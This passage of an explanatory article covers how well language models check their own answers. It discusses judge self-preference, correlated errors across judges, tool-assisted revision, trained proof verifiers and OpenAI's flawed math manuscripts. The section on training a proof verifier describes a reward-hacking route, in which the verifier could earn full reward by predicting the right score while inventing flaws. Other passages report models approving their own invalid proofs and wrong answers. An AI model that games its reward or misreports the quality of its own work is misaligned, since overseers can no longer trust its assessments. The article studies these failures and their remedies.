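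Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The researchers note that this does not establish causation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

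Using both models as checkers can be worse than using one. In the example with 200 wrong answers, the original model accepts 120 of its own errors and the other model accepts 60. If each also rejects an independent 5% of the right answers, both accept 722 right answers. If their verdicts on the wrong answers are independent too, both accept only 36 errors, and 95.3% of the accepted answers are right. But if the original model accepts all 60 errors that the other model accepts, only 92.3% of the accepted answers are right. That is slightly below the 92.7% from using the other model alone, because adding the self-check rejects more right answers and no more wrong ones.

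Larger panels have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for equally correlated measurements gives the same figure:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

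By this formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Adding a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that cheaper, purpose-built judging models shared many errors with language models, so combining the two in sequence gained little.

A second model is still usually worth having. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains from checking when the answering and checking models came from different families. A useful checking model is accurate and makes different mistakes from the answering model, so a developer cannot identify one from accuracy scores alone.

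### Changing the context, the question or the evidence

The simplest remedy is to show the model its answer in a fresh context, without saying who wrote it. This deals with leniency that comes from the conversation itself or from telling the model that the answer is its own. It takes almost no extra effort, so there is little reason not to do it. But even under these conditions, the models that Jin and colleagues tested accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

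Having the model answer again without seeing its earlier answer also prevents that answer from misleading it. This works well for slips that the model is unlikely to repeat, but badly for a stable misconception, as with the medical images. Two matching answers from one model are therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

Asking a narrower question, as MirageCheck does, can sometimes keep a model from repeating its error when it checks its answer. An early form of that check withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had approved and 12.1% of the right ones. Because so many of the approved answers in that study were wrong, this removed 2,809 wrong answers and 1,064 right ones.

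A check with the same rates would be much less useful for a more accurate model. It would remove about 29 wrong answers and 92 right ones from the 880 accepted answers in the earlier example, raising the share that was right only from 86.4% to 88.0%.

None of these methods gives the model new information, but a tool can. In an early example, *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had a model check factual answers by searching Google and mathematical answers by running a program. The model used the result to write a critique, then revised its answer, repeating this for up to three rounds on the factual questions. The table gives the percentage of answers ChatGPT got right. In the "no tool" column, the model followed the same procedure but supplied its own evidence on the factual questions and had no program results on the mathematical ones.

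| Test | First answer | Revised, no tool | Revised, with tool | With tool and oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous trivia (AmbigNQ) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| Multi-step trivia (HotpotQA) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| Maths with tables (TabMWP) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |

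On the factual tests, revision raised scores by an average of 6.7 points with the search engine and 1.5 without it. In mathematics, where the tool ran programs, the average gain was 7.0 points with the tool and 5.5 without it, so the tool added much less. Running a program reveals a crash or an absurd result, but a program that solves the wrong problem can still run without errors. For the older text-davinci-003, revision lowered the score on SVAMP by 3.3 points with or without the tool.

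Part of the factual gain also comes from access to a search engine rather than from checking. A version of ChatGPT that searched while writing its first answer scored 39.1% on HotpotQA, close to the 40.3% it reached by searching during revision. On AmbigNQ, though, searching first gave only 52.0%, so checking afterwards helped there.

Coding agents can check their work by running software tests, but the value of the tests depends on who writes them. If an agent misreads the specification and then writes its own tests, the tests may contain the same misreading, and the incorrect code will pass. Tests that existed before the agent started work avoid this problem.

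### Training a model to grade its own proofs

Ordinary training usually rewards a model for reaching a known final answer, which is hard to apply to proofs. Many proofs have no final answer to check, and bad reasoning can still lead to a right answer. Shao and colleagues report that models trained this way often approve invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. When they asked their own proof-writing model to produce a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to judge the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found errors.

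They first trained that verifier on sample proofs that mathematical experts had scored 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier had to describe any problems and predict the score, and its reward was higher the closer its prediction was. It could therefore get full reward on a bad proof by predicting the right score and inventing the flaws. To prevent this, the researchers added a "meta-verifier", a model trained to judge whether the reported flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs.

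The proof writer then practised writing a proof followed by an assessment of it. Provided the response followed the required format, its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) × quality of the assessment

The proof score here is the verifier's. The table shows the most that the model could earn in different cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Maximum reward |
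|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

A model that fails to prove something does better by admitting it, and better still by finding and fixing the flaw before it finishes. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues had the final model write 64 proofs and assess each one 64 times. The model then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 assessments.

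Human experts graded the model's solutions. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. These results show that a language model's readiness to approve its own work can change.

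Passing 64 checks is strong evidence that a proof is correct only if the checks can make errors independently. If each check has an independent 10% chance of catching a particular flaw, the flawed proof will pass all 64 about 0.1% of the time. If the model has a misconception that hides the flaw every time, the proof will always pass. Requiring a proof to pass every check can also reject correct proofs. If each check has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a correct proof will pass all 64 only about half the time.

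The training carries a similar risk. In the last two rounds, automated labels replaced human ones entirely, and a proof counted as correct if repeated checks found no valid fault. A wrong proof would therefore enter the training data as correct if every check missed its error. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments. The three contests contain only 24 problems, too few to show how often the final system approves a wrong proof. The system used both better checking and a great deal of computation in the contests, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

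### OpenAI's manuscripts and machine-checked proof

Research mathematics is harder to grade than competition mathematics. OpenAI shared attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and warned that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician who helped set the problems, made the same point in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. He thought some of the errors were ones that no human who understood the terms would make.

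A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so that a computer program can check every step. A model can write the formal version of its own proof without weakening the check, because its opinion of the proof has no effect on the result. According to an OpenAI account quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the model to help prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised the work.

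A valid formal proof can still establish the wrong claim. If the model leaves out a condition when it translates a theorem into Lean, Lean will check the mistranslated theorem. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and significance of a formally verified result. This takes much less work than checking a long proof line by line.

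OpenAI's October release covered 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

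The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day failed because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

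The 17 withdrawn or revised papers make up 2.4% of the release. This is a minimum for the error rate, since hardly anyone could have read the rest in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first. That order would have been sensible, particularly for results that other results depend on.

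Asking another model is a poor substitute for an expert or a formal proof. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol assess one of the prominent results, and it labeled the result a serious hallucination, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. Without one of these, nobody can tell whether the model detected a real error or whether this was a false alarm from a weaker model that could not follow the argument.

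### Comparing the remedies

The measured effects in the table come from different tasks and models, so they do not rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, no author named | Leniency towards the model's own message or a "your own" label | Misconceptions the model repeats | The label alone raised scores by 0.43 points out of 7 (Chae and colleagues) |
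| Answering again | Slips, and being misled by the earlier answer | Misconceptions the model repeats | 40% of graph-colouring problems solved, against 38% by revising, with a program as judge (Stechly and colleagues) |
| A different model | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that both models make | Largest gains across model families (Lu and colleagues) |
| A narrower question | Judging the whole problem again in the same way | Misreading the detail itself | Withdrew 23.9% of mistaken approvals and 12.1% of correct ones (Jin and colleagues) |
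| A tool or test | Missing facts, failed calculations, broken code | Misreading the question; tests with the same mistake | +6.7 points on factual questions, against +1.5 without the tool (Gou and colleagues) |
| A trained verifier | Readiness to approve one's own work | Errors that the training labels missed | Quality of analyses up from 0.85 to 0.96 with meta-verification (Shao and colleagues) |
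| Formal proof | Invalid steps | A formal statement that differs from the intended one | No comparable figure |

### Where self-checking is worthwhile

Even the lenient checker in the first example was useful, and it needed no second model, reference answer or human. Of the answers it approved, 86.4% were right, compared with 80% of all answers. Its rejections were more informative. Of the 120 answers it rejected, 80 were wrong, so a person who reviewed only those would find an error in two out of three, compared with one in five when reading at random.

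The evidence suggests using a self-check to decide which outputs need a person's review, a check with a tool or another attempt. A self-check also suits work that a person will read anyway, and tasks such as SAT puzzles, where Stav and colleagues found that models corrected themselves well. When the model is the most capable one available, a weaker outside judge may miss its errors or reject sound work that the judge cannot follow. A well-trained self-check could then be the best automatic option where no formal test exists.

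The advantage shrinks as the model improves. If 950 of the 1,000 answers were right and the checker's rates stayed the same, it would reject about 48 right answers and only 20 wrong ones. Automatically revising every rejected answer could then lower accuracy, because the break-even condition is stricter when more first answers are right.

### What to measure before relying on a self-checker

A developer needs a sample of the model's real answers with reliable labels, and needs the model to check those answers with the same prompt and context as in the finished system. Planted errors are a poor substitute because models catch them far more easily than their own mistakes. Five measurements matter most.

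1. The share of its own wrong answers that the model accepts. To estimate a rate near 60% to within about 10 points, a developer needs around 90 wrong answers. That means labelling about 460 answers if the model is right 80% of the time, and over 1,800 if it is right 95% of the time.
2. The share of its own right answers that it rejects. Without this, a checker that rejects everything would look perfect. If the system revises rejected answers, the developer also has to count how many right ones it spoils.
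3. Both rates for each type of task. A model that accepts 60% of its errors overall might accept 20% of its coding errors and all of its counting errors, if it makes equal numbers of each.
4. The same rates for another checker on the same answers, including how many wrong answers both accept. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find such shared errors before choosing how to combine the judges' votes.
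5. The result of spending the same computation differently, for example on a majority vote over fresh answers. A self-check that improves on the first answer may still do worse than this.

Agreement between a model's answers and its verdicts cannot replace any of these, because a model can agree with its own mistakes. In Mancoridis and Hitzig's clinical data, the more consistent models repeated more of their mistakes. A developer who changes the model also has to repeat the measurements.
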